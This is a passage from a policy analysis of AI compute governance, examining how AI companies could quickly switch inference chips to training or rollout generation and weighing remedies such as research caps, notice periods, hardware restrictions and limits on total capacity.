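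Contracts seem to tie inference capacity to customers only loosely. The clearest exception is the capacity that cloud providers control, which was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. Even big rental deals may be easy to leave. Your AI Reference (2026), relaying CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus under a contract that runs to May 2029, but that either side can end it on 90 days' notice. SpaceX, which trains its own models, could take back about 280,000 H100-equivalents within three months and use them for training.

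Converting a cluster to training takes little time if its network already suits training. After the Colossus deal, Anthropic expected to start running Claude there at large scale within days, according to a statement quoted by Techopedia. That was a switch to inference, but the links between the machines were still in place, so switching back to training should be about as quick. Anthropic also schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, a source told Axios, which is similar to DeepSeek's night shift.

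A site with slow links would need new cables and switches before it could do a large pretraining run. Public data on such a refit are lacking. The closest comparison is the installation of new hardware at the cloud company CoreWeave, which took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Many small sites spread over Asia and Europe would be awkward to combine for pretraining, but they could generate rollouts without any refit.

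Labeling chips as inference capacity gains a company very little if someone checks what the chips do. An auditor with access to the workload records, or an alarm on the network, would detect 500,000 chips switching from inference to training. Whether detection prevents the switch depends on how fast someone can respond and whether the owner still cares about the penalty.

### Possible remedies

A fixed cap on research removes the reward for building capacity, because extra chips don't raise the allowance. But the cap becomes harder to audit as the company grows. On one reading, Dean and Larsen hope for an audit error of 6% of total compute. After a year of 2.5-fold growth, that error would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, as much as the whole cap in the table. A government also has to choose the size of the cap. If each company may keep some fraction of its research from the year before, every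 company that sees the law coming will expand its research first. A single cap for all companies would avoid that, but it would hardly restrict a small laboratory and would sharply cut research at the largest.

A regulator could get much the same effect by lowering the percentage as capacity grows, from 15% to 6% after a year of 2.5-fold growth. The AI Futures Project already wants shares that adjust to what models can do. Adjusting them for capacity as well would be simple, since total capacity is relatively easy to measure.

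Another option is to slow conversion by law, for example by requiring 90 days' notice before a company moves a large block of chips from customers to research. This would give inspectors and rival companies time to react. The rule would also forbid the routine switching that companies do at night, so more chips would sit idle when demand was low, though a small allowance for daily switching would reduce this. But a notice period binds only those who still obey the law, so once an agreement has collapsed, only a physical obstacle would delay conversion.

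Removing the fast network from inference sites, as Plan A would do, creates such an obstacle. If a refit takes between several weeks and three months, the 30-day training run becomes a project of two to four months, and inspectors can see the work. Chips that are bad at training, such as the Groq 3, would be a stronger barrier, since the owner would have to replace them. Neither measure does much to stop inference chips from generating rollouts, so a company with enough ordinary chips for the RL updates could still convert the rest to that use.

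Hardware restrictions work poorly with a percentage cap unless the law excludes restricted chips from the total. If they count, every 100,000 H100-equivalents of inference-only hardware would allow a company to use about 17,600 H100-equivalents of ordinary hardware for research. The rule would then reward the company for moving its customers onto restricted chips to free its older, unrestricted ones.

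A limit on total capacity is the only one of these remedies that directly reduces the reserve, and it could still allow some growth. If a government let each company's capacity grow 1.5-fold each year instead of 2.5-fold, a company under a 15% cap would need about 44 months to get its research back to the old level, compared with 19. Customers would presumably pay higher prices, since demand already exceeds supply. Companies would also ask who would cover the hundreds of billions of dollars they had promised to suppliers, in some cases for capacity that starts as late as 2031.

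A lower total would also make hidden chips more important. The roughly 300,000 chips that Plan A's inspectors might miss are 1.5% of the current stock. If governments reduced the legal stock to one million, the hidden chips would equal 30% of it, and whoever held them could become a serious competitor.
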